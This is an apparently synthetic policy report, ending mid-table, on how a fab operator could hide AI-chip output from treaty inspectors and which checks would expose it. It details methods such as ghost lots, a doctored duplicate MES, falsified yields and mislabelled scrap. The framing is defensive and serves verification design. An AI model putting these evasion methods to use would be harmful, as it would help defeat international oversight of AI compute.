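# How undeclared AI chips could be made inside a declared fab, and which checks would reveal it

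## What a declared fab reports and what it could hide

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, turns blank silicon discs into computer chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the number of fabs that can make the processors used to train and run the largest AI systems at fewer than twenty. These AI chips are costly and specialised, and a frontier AI system needs thousands of them. Researchers who want states to limit dangerous AI development have therefore proposed controlling the chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the political prospects of an AI agreement can depend on whether its parties can verify it, and inspectors can count physical objects more easily than they can police software.

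No agreement of this kind is in force, but several drafts exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full text. It would require states to keep any group of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s (an AI processor first sold in 2022) in declared facilities open to inspection, and to update a register of those groups at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years to complete a training run of the size that the draft prohibits.

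Such a register is reliable only if the count of chips produced is accurate. Suppose a fab makes 500,000 AI chips in a year and its state declares 450,000. Inspectors could find every declared chip in its registered data centre and no violations there, and the state would still have 50,000 chips that they have no reason to look for. A cap on production would need the same count. The draft lets its governing council limit how many AI chips the parties make each year, so that no state can stockpile chips, leave the agreement and race ahead.

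*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives another reason to care about the fab. It compares eight proposals and finds that, as AI systems come to need fewer chips, enforcement would break down first in the search for hidden data centres, because small ones look like ordinary buildings. It adds that if no new chip can escape monitoring, inspectors need to make that search only once, when the agreement starts. If a declared fab undercounts its output, one search is no longer enough, because the fab would keep supplying new chips to places nobody is searching.

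### Secret fabs, stolen chips and uncounted production

Koopmanschap and Barten think a state could not feasibly build a secret fab today to make frontier AI chips outside the agreement, because the plant would be too large and complex. They think this will likely remain true for some years. They also note that the industry depends on very few suppliers. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet printing machines, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips.

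Theft of counted chips is a different violation, in which the fab reports honestly and the chips later go missing from a lorry, a warehouse or a data centre. Each stolen chip has an entry in the register, so inspectors can pick entries at random and ask to see the chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes this type of check.

Uncounted production in a declared fab leaves no such entry. The building and machines are legal, and inspectors may visit every week, but some of the chips are never counted. This report is about that violation.

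Baker found that inspectors working under the older nuclear safeguards agreements repeatedly failed to detect secret sites, but he found no case of a state attempting to divert a significant quantity of material from a declared site under those safeguards. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to do so but never did. This might suggest that accounting at declared sites works and deters cheating, and that secret production inside a declared fab is the least likely of the three. But those states also had the option of a secret site. If a secret fab is out of reach, a would-be cheater has to reconsider the declared one, which offers trained staff, working machines and an innocent explanation for every delivery. Inspectors can detect uranium centrifuges by the particles they scatter, but Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI, and an uncounted chip is physically the same as a counted one.

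### One wafer from blank silicon to test

The raw material is a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon 300 millimetres across and less than a millimetre thick. Specialist suppliers deliver the wafers blank. Production begins with the wafer start, when the operator releases a wafer into processing.

A fab moves and records wafers in lots, usually of up to 25 in one sealed pod. The software that runs the factory floor, called the manufacturing execution system (MES), keeps the records. When a planner starts a lot, the MES assigns it an identity, a product code and a route, which is the ordered list of steps it must go through. Overhead vehicles then carry the pod from machine to machine.

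Making the chip consists of building up patterned layers, one on top of another, by repeating a cycle:

1. A machine deposits a thin film of material on the wafer and another coats it with a light-sensitive resist.
2. A lithography scanner shines light through or off a mask, a plate that carries the pattern of one layer, and so prints that pattern into the resist.
3. A developer washes away part of the resist, and an etching machine removes the film wherever the resist no longer protects it.
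4. Further machines strip the remaining resist, clean the wafer and, at some layers, polish it flat or implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts.

An advanced chip needs several dozen patterned layers. The first layers form the transistors, and the later ones form the metal wiring that connects them. Making the chip takes about a thousand steps, many of them cleaning and measurement, and each wafer takes about three months to finish.

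A fab cannot print a chip design without that design's masks, which together are called a mask set. A mask set for an advanced chip costs many millions of dollars, but once it exists, the fab can use it to print undeclared wafers as easily as declared ones.

Every processing machine keeps a tool log, which records the wafers it handled, the recipe and time for each, and often readings of temperature, pressure or gas flow. When a batch of chips fails, engineers use these logs to find the machine that all the bad wafers had in common. A fab therefore holds two overlapping accounts of the same wafer, one in the MES and one spread across hundreds of machines from different makers. To hide a lot, an operator has to keep it out of both accounts or alter what they show.

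In normal operation, wafers can be missing from the product count for legitimate reasons. Engineers split a lot to try a process change on a few wafers, or to redo a badly printed layer, and merge it again afterwards. Some wafers break or go through the wrong recipe, and the operator records them as scrap, to be destroyed or reclaimed. These losses lower the line yield, which is the share of started wafers that finish processing. Fabs also run many non-product wafers to test and condition the machines.

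In the final step, wafer test, fine probes touch each die, the piece of silicon that will become one chip, and a test program sorts the working dies from the dead ones. The share that works is the die yield. The test equipment typically also burns an identifier into each die, the electronic chip ID (ECID), which usually encodes the die's lot, wafer and position. The largest AI dies measure around 800 square millimetres, so a wafer holds only about sixty, and because one defect can ruin a whole die, large dies fail more often than small ones. The wafers then go, often to another site, to be cut up, and the good dies are packaged with memory.

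Two sums connect these quantities:

*wafers started = wafers finished + wafers scrapped + growth in wafers still in process*

*good dies = wafers finished × dies per wafer × die yield*

The reference fab is hypothetical and starts 50,000 wafers a month, in 2,000 lots of 25. Processing takes three months, so about 150,000 wafers in some 6,000 lots are in the building at any moment. An inspector cannot simply compare this month's starts with this month's output, because the wafers finishing this month were started three months ago.

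Baker's hypothetical agreement obliges states to report the machines that make AI chips and the chips themselves, with their locations, specifications and identifiers. To check the reported number of chips, an inspectorate would also need to know how many wafers were started and scrapped, how many were finished for each design, and the yields. All of these figures come from the operator.

The operator can therefore falsify any of these figures. It can leave a wafer start out of the MES (a ghost lot), or run machines at hours when its logs show them idle. It can split a lot and drop part of it from the records, or write off good wafers as scrap. At test, it can record working dies as failed. It can also count every wafer correctly but put the wrong product name on some, so that AI chips pass as phone chips. Each of these methods is the core of a diversion pathway. A pathway consists of the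 steps that keep production out of the declared count and the false records that hide it.

### Eight measures for checking the count

An inspectorate has eight broad ways to test the operator's figures.

| Measure | What inspectors do |
|---|---|
| Wafer-start accounting | They count the blank wafers that enter the fab and check that declared starts, remaining stock and returns add up to that number. |
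| Mask control | They register every mask set that can print an AI chip and keep track of where the plates are and how often the operator uses them. |
| Tool and MES log audit | They compare the MES records of each lot with the logs of the machines, looking for wafers that appear in one and are absent from the other. |
| Utility metering | They measure the electricity, purified water and process gases that the fab consumes and estimate from them how many wafers it processed. |
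| Sampling of wafers | They pull wafers at random from the line or the store and check identity, design and stage of processing against the records. |
| Witnessed scrap destruction | They require the operator to keep rejected wafers and dies until an inspector has counted them and watched their destruction. |
| Die ID registry | They hold a list of the ECIDs of all dies tested, working or dead, so that anyone who later finds a chip can look it up. |
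| Exit monitoring | They watch every door and loading dock through which wafers or dies could leave and match what goes out against declared shipments. |

The measures differ in how much they depend on the operator's honesty. A log audit compares two sets of records that the same company keeps. It will catch a careless cheater, and forging a thousand machine entries per wafer so that they all agree is hard, but a consistent forgery would pass. Meters that inspectors own and counts they make themselves at the dock don't rely on the company's records, but they have other weaknesses, mainly imprecision.

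The chip industry is already working on something close to the log audit. SEMI, its trade association, promotes traceability, in which cryptography links the record of each process step to the next so that later tampering can be detected. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* (2026) reports a talk by Prabhu Jayanna of the chip designer AMD about proving where a device came from and how it was made. These schemes are meant for buyers worried about counterfeits or sabotage. They can show that nobody altered a record, which would also be useful to inspectors, but they can't detect a wafer that was never recorded.

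Sampling has a similar weakness if inspectors draw from the operator's own list of lots, because a ghost lot is not on the list and cannot be selected, however large the sample. Inspectors need to draw from everything physically in the building and be able to recognise an illicit wafer. If 500 of the reference fab's 50,000 monthly wafers were illicit, a random sample of 100 would then have about a 63 per cent chance of revealing at least one, and a sample of 300 about 95 per cent.

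### Published proposals for monitoring fabs

The proposals so far cover fabs only briefly. In the comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten, six of the eight proposals include some tracking of chip production, but only three include fab inspections. Tracking has to start from a count of the chips made, and someone has to check that count at the fab.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists fab inspection as one of ten methods. Inspectors would try to establish how many chips a site makes and whether they conform to any agreed hardware rules. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) gives two examples of what inspectors might enforce: a maximum number of chips, or a rule that the fab makes only authorised designs. The paper also covers fabs that the parties have agreed to close, where satellite images and electricity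 monitoring can confirm the shutdown. Confirming a shutdown is much easier than counting chips, because a closed fab should draw very little power, whereas a few per cent of extra production in a running fab could go unnoticed within ordinary variation.

Baker's appendix on chip accounts goes into the most detail. He offers it as a demonstration that reliable checking could draw mostly on methods with successful nuclear precedents, and he says explicitly that it is not a policy recommendation. For an operator that declares its machines truthfully and under-reports what they produce, he suggests:

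- instruments on the chip-making machines, or on their power supply, to measure production levels;
- monitoring of the fab's purchases, to catch undeclared orders of manufacturing materials;
- continuous monitoring of the fab's perimeter and gates, to catch undeclared shipments of chips.

To detect undeclared machines inside a declared fab, he would have inspectors search the site for equipment missing from the declaration and compare the building with its declared layout to find hidden rooms. He would again monitor purchases, this time of machines as well as materials, perhaps with cameras at the few relevant suppliers. He would also watch the gates for machines or components coming in and chips going out.

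Several of the eight measures come from this list. Purchase monitoring becomes wafer-start accounting, the instruments on power systems become utility metering, and gate monitoring becomes exit monitoring. Baker's suggestions for fabs include nothing like mask control, which is a little surprising because a fab can't make wafers of a given design without that design's masks.

Baker's appendix treats under-reporting as a single act, but the strength of his three countermeasures depends on which method the operator picks. An operator that declares all its wafers but records some working dies as dead needs no extra materials, machine hours or power, so the first two countermeasures would not detect it. Only the third, monitoring the fab's gates, might catch it. An operator that runs undeclared wafers could be caught by any of the three.

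Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of "physical inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs" as High and estimate that it would take less than a year to put in place. It would involve human inspectors, cameras, inventory audits and interviews with employees. The inspectors would confirm that a fab has the capacity it claims, builds any agreed safeguards into its chips, and does not produce or distribute chips without authorisation.

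A "High" rating means that the paper identifies no major technological hurdle. It also presupposes political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The paper calls its assumptions very optimistic and reports low confidence in most of its estimates. The rating concerns whether states could put inspectors and cameras into fabs quickly, not how often those inspectors would notice a false count. Confirming a fab's capacity would do little to reveal one, because a fab can have the capacity it declared and still make more chips than it reports. The paper rates tracking raw materials and components Medium, with one to three years of work, and questions whether the materials are specific enough to AI to be worth following. Blank wafers go into chips of every sort, but that matters less at the loading dock of a single declared fab, where an inspector needs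 only a total.

Article VI of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues puts chip production under the supervision of the agreement's technical body. Monitoring would run from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly until the chips sit in declared facilities, and would also cover the specialised memory that AI chips need. The draft leaves the monitoring methods, and even the definitions of an AI chip and a chip production facility, to an unwritten annex. Wherever tracking is not feasible or not in place, production of AI chips must stop, so an operator that obstructs inspectors would also lose its legitimate business. Article V treats broken or defective AI chips as working ones until the technical body has certified their destruction, and forbids destroying them without oversight. If the annex extended that rule to rejected wafers and bare dies, a fab could destroy this scrap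 only under oversight.

The paper cites as a precedent the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which allowed thirteen years of inspections at former missile production sites. Inspectors could monitor the gates continuously, and could weigh and sometimes X-ray any departing vehicle large enough to hold a relevant missile. The paper acknowledges that chips are harder to inspect, because their function can't be determined by looking at them from outside. A full lot of 25 wafers also weighs little more than three kilograms without its pod, so inspectors at a fab could not exempt small vehicles.

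The most recent work is *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It surveys the ways an attacker could compromise a chip between design and manufacture, and the available countermeasures. It concludes that no single technique protects sufficiently, and recommends layers of checks run by neutral third parties, with the strictest for the most critical chips. To support these checks, it recommends sharing data in ways that keep trade secrets private.

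Their concern is hardware integrity, which is a separate problem from output. A backdoor changes the chip, so close examination might reveal it. Hiding a chip from the count changes only the paperwork, so examining the chip can reveal the omission only if there is a registry to check it against. Their conclusion about layers probably still applies to counting because, as Baker's list shows, a measure that tracks materials can't detect a lie about yield. Their point about privacy applies more directly. Yields and process recipes are among a chipmaker's most closely guarded secrets, and several of the eight measures would bring inspectors near them.

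Wasil and colleagues call for red-team exercises, in which analysts try to defeat a verification scheme as a cheater would, before anyone relies on it. For a fab, the analysts would work through the diversion pathways one at a time.

### The assumed adversary

The assumed adversary is a fab operator that controls its own records. It can edit the MES, alter or delete tool logs, invent yield figures and decide which employees an inspector meets. It knows the inspection rules in advance and has had time to prepare.

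The fab's operator may also have its state's support, and that is the case to plan for in an agreement between rival powers. Scher and Thiergart write about governments that spend billions of dollars on AI projects and potentially billions more on defeating verification. A state can do things for a fab that the company could not do alone. It might supply blank wafers from a domestic maker and leave them out of the trade statistics, instruct the power company to supply false bills, threaten employees who might talk, or provide a guarded plant for packaging the hidden dies. An operator acting alone must hide the scheme from its own government as well as from foreign inspectors, and any engineer who knows about it could reveal it.

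This section assumes that the state cheats covertly. A state that expels inspectors and runs its fabs openly also breaks the agreement, but that breach is obvious without a wafer count. A covert cheater has to weigh each extra chip against the risk of exposure, so even an imperfect check has some value.

We also need to limit what the adversary can do, or no measure could work. We assume it cannot tamper unnoticed with the inspectors' own instruments and seals, rewrite the sales records of suppliers in other countries, or choose which wafers the inspectors sample. These limits are debatable, because a capable intelligence service might well get into an inspector's sensor. A measure that looks independent of the operator would then be one more record the adversary controls.

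Scher and Thiergart want verification to make violations orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a prohibited training run take more than a hundred times as long. They don't require perfect detection, and they accept that weaker measures can help in combination. For a fab, the nearest equivalent is to keep hidden output so low that a cheater would need many years to collect a useful number of chips.

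## How a diversion path analysis works and how many wafers a cheater needs

Wasil and colleagues want analysts to try to defeat a verification scheme before anyone relies on it. American nuclear plants did something similar in the 1970s. The US Atomic Energy Commission wanted to know whether a plant's own controls would reveal an employee who stole plutonium and hid the loss in the records. The National Bureau of Standards, a federal measurement laboratory, developed a procedure called diversion path analysis to find out. *Practicality of Diversion Path Analysis* (Murphey and Schleter, 1974) describes a trial that staff of the Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado helped to run. *Diversion Path Analysis Handbook* (Goodwin, Schleter and Maltese, 1978) sets out the procedure as a manual.

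### Playing the thief

The analysts first divide the plant into small steps called unit processes. A new step begins wherever the material changes form, wherever a flow of material starts, ends or joins another, and wherever someone records a figure that matters to the accounts. For each step, the analysts list everything that goes in and out. Besides feed and product, Goodwin and colleagues list six flows: scrap on its way to recovery, waste, laboratory samples, and three kinds of recycled material. The analysts then work out how much moves in each flow, how often, and which employee controls it.

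In a fab, the side flows would be reworked wafers, broken wafers, test wafers and the small groups that engineers split off for experiments. Most of the thousand or so processing steps leave the number of wafers unchanged, so only the steps where a count begins or changes need attention: the wafer start, every split and merge, every decision to scrap, wafer test, and the loading dock.

Next, the analysts ask how someone working at each step could steal material and what he would have to do to the records. He may leave them as they are, falsify an entry he is responsible for making, or alter someone else's. He may also replace what he took with a dummy. The analysts consider how attractive the material is, how many separate removals he needs, what access he has and whether he has an accomplice.

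Each of these choices has a weight between 0 and 1, and multiplying the weights gives a score that ranks the paths from simple to complicated. The weights are judgements about how hard a path is to carry out, not how likely a thief is to choose it. In the 1974 trial, each extra accomplice divided the weight by three, so a theft by four people scored about 0.04, compared with 1 for a lone theft. Splitting the theft into several removals divided the weight by the square root of the number of removals. Of the 3,000 paths listed, 306 scored 0.1 or more, and Murphey and Schleter concentrated on those. They advised at least a cursory look at the paths just below 0.1. The 1978 manual has a team try sixteen general types of path at every workstation that handles very attractive material.

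For each path that seems to work, the team records the first anomaly certain to follow, such as a weight that differs between sender and receiver, an unusual yield, a missing item or a form out of sequence. The team also records who would notice the anomaly, how many days that would take, and what innocent cause could produce it. A low yield, for instance, might come from an operator's processing mistake. If no anomaly would appear, or it would appear too late, the team has found a gap in the controls and proposes a fix.

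One example in the handbook applies well to chips. A worker takes plutonium from a 1,000-gram casting and replaces it with inert material, and the laboratory can measure the plutonium content to within 1 per cent. The measurement will reveal a theft of 10 grams or more but not a smaller one, so a patient worker could take slightly less than 10 grams from each of fifty-odd castings and end up with 500 grams, the threshold the analysis uses for plutonium. The handbook therefore requires the team to look for a second indicator that covers the smaller amounts. A fab has the same problem wherever inspectors rely on a figure with a margin of error, such as a yield or an electricity reading, unless someone adds up the small shortfalls over time.

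### When the operator is the thief

Goodwin and colleagues leave senior managers out of the analysis because, they reason, managers who wanted to steal could probably use their access to the control and accounting systems to hide the removal completely. An inspectorate would have to change the method before using it, because a fab operator that controls its own records is the case they excluded.

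In a plutonium plant, a colleague or foreman spots an underweight casting and reports it. The biggest change in a cheating fab is that these people work for the cheater, so an indicator is useful only if it reaches an inspector through something the operator doesn't control, such as the inspector's own instrument or a foreign supplier's sales records. In the handbook's example of collusion, a casting operator can't steal from a finished piece of plutonium as long as the vault custodian weighs it and reports any shortfall, but he can if the custodian joins the plot and stays quiet.

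Involving more people also becomes easier. The 1974 weights put a ten-person plot at about 0.00005, so low that no one would examine it. But a fab manager can assign ten people to a job, and most of them need not know what it is for. The number of people still matters, because anyone who understands the job may talk to an inspector, but a factor of three per person no longer describes the difficulty.

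The plutonium teams listed innocent causes so that investigators could rule them out. An operator can use the same list to choose its excuse in advance, and pick the pathway whose traces look most like a month of poor production.

The ranking of materials also needs revision. In the trial, scrap accounted for only 14 of the 306 leading paths, against 192 for feed and product. Scrap plutonium needs chemical recovery before use, but a good wafer that the operator has labelled as scrap does not, so analysts should rank it by its true condition.

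Nuclear analysts have since built related methods that treat the state as the adversary. In *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, Listner, Canty and colleagues map a state's options as a network whose links are activities. A state can divert material from a declared facility, misuse such a facility, import material secretly or process it in a secret plant. Experts grade each link from 0 (very attractive) to 3 (very unattractive) for technical difficulty, time and cost. Software then adds up the averaged grades along every possible route.

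The distinction between diversion and misuse is helpful for fabs. An operator that writes off good wafers as scrap is diverting material that already appears in the accounts, so inspectors may catch it by following each recorded wafer to its end. That check won't reveal a ghost lot, in which the operator misuses a declared plant to process wafers that were never recorded.

Listner and colleagues then treat inspection as a game between the state and the inspectorate. If β is the probability that a path goes undetected, *d* the value of success to the state and *b* the cost of exposure, the state's expected payoff from cheating is:

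*dβ − b(1 − β)*

Leaving false alarms aside, a state does better by complying once β falls below *d / (b + d)*. If exposure would hurt it four times as much as success would help it, any chance of detection above 20 per cent makes cheating the worse choice. Nobody can measure *b* and *d* for a real government, so the formula is more useful for comparing pathways than for predicting behaviour. It does explain why a mediocre check can deter a state that fears exposure but would do little against one that doesn't.

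A pathway also has to be specific before anyone can judge it. *A Framework for Nuclear Facility Safeguard Evaluation* (Iamsumang, 2010) tests its framework on Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant and defines each scenario by its target material, location, technique, evasion tactics and amount per attempt. In a fab, one scenario might be that the operator takes two finished AI wafers from each lot after wafer test, writes them off as scrap, and leaves broken wafers of another product in the scrap bin. Taking a whole lot at once would be a different scenario, because it leaves a larger gap in fewer places.

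### Two balances and six ways to falsify them

To go undetected, every diversion path has to pass both the wafer balance and the die balance. The wafer balance compares wafer starts with the total of finished wafers, scrap and growth in work in process (the wafers still on the floor). The die balance multiplies finished wafers by dies per wafer and die yield to get the expected number of good dies.

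In a hypothetical month, the reference fab starts 50,000 wafers, finishes 48,500, scraps 1,000 and ends with 500 more on the floor than it had at the beginning, so the wafer balance closes. If the operator wants to hide 300 wafers' worth of AI dies from inspectors each month, each of the six pathways requires falsifying a different part of the calculation.

| Pathway | What the operator falsifies | Why the sums still close |
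|---|---|---|
| Ghost lots | Wafers started and wafers finished, both too low | The hidden wafers are missing from both sides |
| After-hours runs | The same two terms, and the machine time, which neither sum includes | As for ghost lots |
| Split lots | Wafers finished, too low | The operator books the missing wafers as scrap or as still in process |
| Inflated scrap | Wafers scrapped, too high, and wafers finished, too low | The wafers move from one term to another |
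| Falsified yield | Die yield, too low | Every wafer count is true, and the good dies are only a product of the operator's figures |
| Mislabelled products | Wafers finished of the AI design, too low, and of another design, too high | The total for the whole fab is true |

Accounts that balance are therefore no evidence of honesty, because a competent cheater will always make them balance. A mismatch would suggest a careless operator or an honest mistake. Inspectors learn something only when they replace one of the operator's figures with their own, for example by counting the blank wafers that arrive or the rejected wafers in the scrap store. They also need both balances for each chip design, since a fab-wide total would miss every mislabelled wafer.

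The 300 wafers diverted each month are only 0.6 per cent of starts, but booking them as scrap would raise reported scrap by 30 per cent, from 1,000 wafers to 1,300. Recording them as work in process would hide them only temporarily, because a wafer takes about three months to finish. If the operator kept adding 300 a month to work in process, after a year it would have to explain 3,600 wafers that never came out.

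### From hidden dies back to wafers

The figure of 300 comes from an illustrative calculation that works backwards from 100,000 hidden dies a year. It uses the 814 mm² die of Nvidia's H100 on a standard 300 mm wafer.

A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer is:

*gross dies = πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A)*

Here *d* is the wafer's diameter and *A* is the area of one die. The first term, the wafer's area divided by the die's area, is 86.8. The second term subtracts 23.4 for incomplete dies at the wafer's edge, leaving about 63 whole dies. The exact number depends on the shape of the die, the gaps between dies and the unusable rim of the wafer.

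Some of those 63 will have defects. The simplest model, named after the Poisson distribution, assumes that defects fall at random and that any one of them kills a die:

*die yield = e^(−A × D)*

*D* is the defect density, the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. At 0.1, a die of 8.14 cm² has 0.814 defects on average, and the chance that it has none is about 44 per cent. A wafer then gives 28 perfect dies, and the rest follows by division:

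1. 100,000 dies need about 3,570 finished wafers, or 143 full lots.
2. The reference fab starts 600,000 wafers a year, so the hidden wafers are about 0.6 per cent of its starts.
3. Each lot spends a quarter of a year on the floor, so if the operator spreads the hidden lots evenly, about 36 of them are in the building at any moment, among some 6,000.

That many wafers must reach the end of the line. If 5 per cent of the hidden wafers break or are misprocessed on the way, the operator has to start about 3,760. Falsifying yield requires no hidden wafers, because the operator takes the dies from wafers it has already declared.

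A cheater doesn't need perfect dies. Designers build large chips from many copies of the same block so that the factory can switch off a faulty copy and still sell the chip. The H100's die has 144 main computing blocks, and the product uses at most 132 of them. If half of the die's area consists of blocks that the factory can switch off, and it never runs out of spares, only defects in the other half ruin a die. The yield then rises to 67 per cent, each wafer gives 42 usable dies, and 100,000 dies need about 2,380 wafers. That is 96 lots, or 0.4 per cent of yearly starts. A state that wants chips for its own use could accept dies that no customer would buy, and so need fewer wafers. The minimum, with every die usable, is about 1,590.

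Both the one-half figure and the defect density are assumptions. Chipmakers rarely publish current values for their leading processes, so the answer is better given as a range.

| Defects per cm² | Perfect dies per wafer | Wafers for 100,000 perfect dies | Usable dies per wafer with salvage | Wafers for 100,000 usable dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 42 | 2,380 | 51 | 1,960 |
| 0.1 | 28 | 3,570 | 42 | 2,380 |
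| 0.2 | 12 | 8,330 | 28 | 3,570 |

The Poisson model also somewhat underestimates the yield of large dies, because real defects tend to cluster and several defects on the same die ruin only that die. A common correction for moderate clustering raises the yield at 0.1 defects per cm² from 44 to about 51 per cent, or 32 perfect dies per wafer. Even the worst case in the table requires only 1.4 per cent of the reference fab's yearly wafer starts.

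If a tenth of the reference fab's wafers carry AI dies, it makes about 1.7 million perfect AI dies a year, and 100,000 hidden dies are about 6 per cent of that. Inspectors who can isolate the AI wafers are therefore looking for a share ten times larger than the 0.6 per cent that inspectors watching the whole plant would have to find. Nvidia's Blackwell processors, the generation after the H100, join two dies of roughly this size in one package, so 100,000 hidden dies would make only 50,000 of them.

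### How many hidden dies would matter

Nuclear inspectors have an agreed figure for how much material a cheater needs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a "significant quantity" of each material as the amount it estimates one weapon requires. Baker gives these amounts as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and notes that critics think they could be two to eight times too high. For the most sensitive materials, the agency aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion of that size. It inspects every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a bomb.

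A bomb requires a minimum amount of plutonium, but a cheater with half as many chips can often do the same job in about twice the time. Any threshold for hidden dies is therefore a political choice about how much computing power the parties can tolerate outside the agreement.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would set that tolerance very low. Its monitoring begins at sixteen H100s, and a single wafer yields 28 good dies. No inspectorate could promise to notice one diverted wafer in 600,000, so inspectors can't enforce such an agreement's limit on small clusters at the fab. But larger diversions would make a prohibited training run much faster. If the work divided perfectly, a run that takes sixteen H100s two years would take 10,000 of them a little over a day and 100,000 about three hours. Real clusters lose some efficiency, but under that agreement even 10,000 hidden dies would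 be a serious failure.

An agreement meant mainly to prevent a secret rival to the largest AI companies could tolerate more diverted dies. xAI opened its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 2024 with 100,000 H100s, and companies have built larger ones since. At that scale, 10,000 dies would be a minor addition to a state's declared stock, but 100,000 would be a substantial hidden programme.

The smaller quantity, 10,000 dies a year, is much harder to find because it needs only about 360 wafers a year, or 0.06 per cent of the reference fab's starts. That is fifteen lots, with about four in the fab at any time. After ten years the operator would have 100,000 dies, although the oldest would be well behind the newest declared chips.

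Plutonium analysts faced the same trade-off. Murphey and Schleter set their threshold at a tenth of the material that might suffice for a crude bomb. For plutonium, they justified this partly by the cost of more precise information and the normal fluctuations of the process. The same rule would turn a danger level of 100,000 dies into a detection goal of 10,000. We think 10,000 a year is the better design goal, since it leaves time to react before the hidden stock becomes large. But the goal is useful only if some combination of measures can meet it, and an inspectorate may have to accept a high chance of catching a diversion of 100,000 dies and a modest chance of catching one of 10,000.

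How the operator spreads the theft matters as much as the total. The 3,570 wafers could be 143 complete lots, or one wafer from each of 3,570 lots, which is about 15 per cent of the lots that the reference fab starts in a year. Baker explains that IAEA inspectors prepare for both patterns. They make quick, rough measurements of many containers to find a large loss from a few, and precise measurements of a random sample to find small losses from many. A fab inspectorate would similarly need a fast check for missing or unexplained lots and a careful count of the wafers in a sample of lots. The threshold would determine the sample sizes.

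### Diversion from declared nuclear sites

Baker finds that no state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a declared nuclear site. The finding draws on about fifty years of comprehensive safeguards, under which a state declares all its nuclear material to the IAEA, at facilities in dozens of countries. Seven states pursued nuclear weapons while they were party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which barred them from having such weapons. The known diversions, in a few countries such as Yugoslavia and South Korea, involved far less than a significant quantity.

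Baker found no larger ones in a wide range of published material and infers that there were none, but a well-kept secret would not appear there. He thinks there are probably few such secrets, partly because states that build a bomb usually want others to know, for deterrence or prestige, and partly because new governments sometimes expose what their predecessors did. The first reason is weaker for chips, because a state gains much of the benefit of a hidden data centre without telling anyone about it.

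The closest parallel to a fab that underreports its production is North Korea. When it accepted comprehensive safeguards, the IAEA's first inspections found that it had processed more plutonium than it had declared. The diplomacy that followed failed to stop North Korea from getting the bomb.

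## Ghost lots and their supply of blank wafers

A ghost lot is a group of wafers that a fab processes but omits from its declared records. The fab makes them with the same machines and masks as declared wafers, and they yield the same chips. Making 100,000 undeclared AI dies a year at the reference fab takes about 300 finished ghost wafers a month, or twelve lots, with about 36 ghost lots in process at any time. The operator also needs spare machine hours, and using them leaves traces too.

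Commercial chip buyers have a similar worry. A columnist in the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering asks whether a customer who orders 500,000 chips and receives them on time can be sure the fab made no more. The columnist suggests asking the fab for permission to watch, but plainly expects it to refuse. So the company that designed an AI chip probably can't tell inspectors how many the fab made.

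### Three ways to keep a lot off the books

The crudest kind of ghost lot has no entry in any of the fab's records. Such a lot is hard to process because software controls a modern fab. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2023), an industry planning document, requires the automated transport system to connect directly with every production and measuring machine on the line. When a carrier (the sealed pod that holds a lot) arrives at a machine, the machine reads its identity and the fab's computers supply the recipe. For a lot with no entry in the MES, workers would have to carry the pod by hand, switch the machine to manual and choose the recipe themselves.

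A lot that goes through a thousand steps in ninety days averages about eleven steps a day. At that rate, 36 ghost lots would need some 400 manual steps a day, or one every three and a half minutes around the clock. Several steps can share one visit to a machine, which means fewer trips, but many workers on every shift would still see the work. Four ghost lots, enough for 10,000 dies a year, would need about 45 steps a day, which a small trusted crew might manage.

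The second form gives the ghost lot the identity of a real one, so two groups of 25 wafers share one lot number and one history in the MES. The MES is designed to track each lot in one place, so the operator has to run the ghost lot behind the original and explain its visits as repeats. That explanation works for printing, since fabs do strip and reprint bad layers. Etching and implanting can't be undone and repeated, so the operator would have to delete the second visit from the log of every machine that does those steps.

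A declared carrier can also hide ghost wafers in its empty slots. A carrier usually has 25 slots, and a lot that engineers have split may fill only ten. IEEE reports that fab software commonly supports several lots in one carrier, although mixing products within a lot is still relatively rare. Inspectors who count only carriers would miss the ghost wafers, so they have to count the wafers inside.

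In the third form, the operator keeps two versions of the MES. It enters every ghost lot in the true version and runs it like any other lot, but shows inspectors a copy from which software has removed the ghost lots. Most employees would notice nothing, because a ghost lot looks like ordinary work on their screens. Only the people who maintain the copy need to know that some lots are hidden. For twelve lots a month, this is probably the most practical form.

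Then the hard part is keeping the copy consistent with everything else an inspector might see, including the machines' own logs, the counters that show how many wafers a chamber has processed since its last cleaning, and the service notes that equipment makers keep after their visits. If an inspector copies a lot number from a worker's screen and can't find it in the official MES, the scheme is exposed.

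### What each ghost lot leaves behind

Every form of ghost lot needs six things, and each normally creates a record. The table is based on an analysis of how a fab works, not on any published case.

| What the lot needs | Record it normally creates | What the operator has to falsify |
|---|---|---|
| Blank wafers | Supplier's invoice and packing list, dock receipt, wafer identities at the start | The delivery, or the fate of wafers it bought for another purpose |
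| A carrier | A reading of the pod's tag at each machine and storage shelf | The readings, or the tag itself by copying another pod's |
| A route in the transport system | A job for each move, with origin, destination and time | Hundreds of moves per lot, or none if workers carry the pod |
| Recipes | An entry on each machine for the recipe, chamber, wafer and time | About 1,000 entries per wafer, on machines from many makers |
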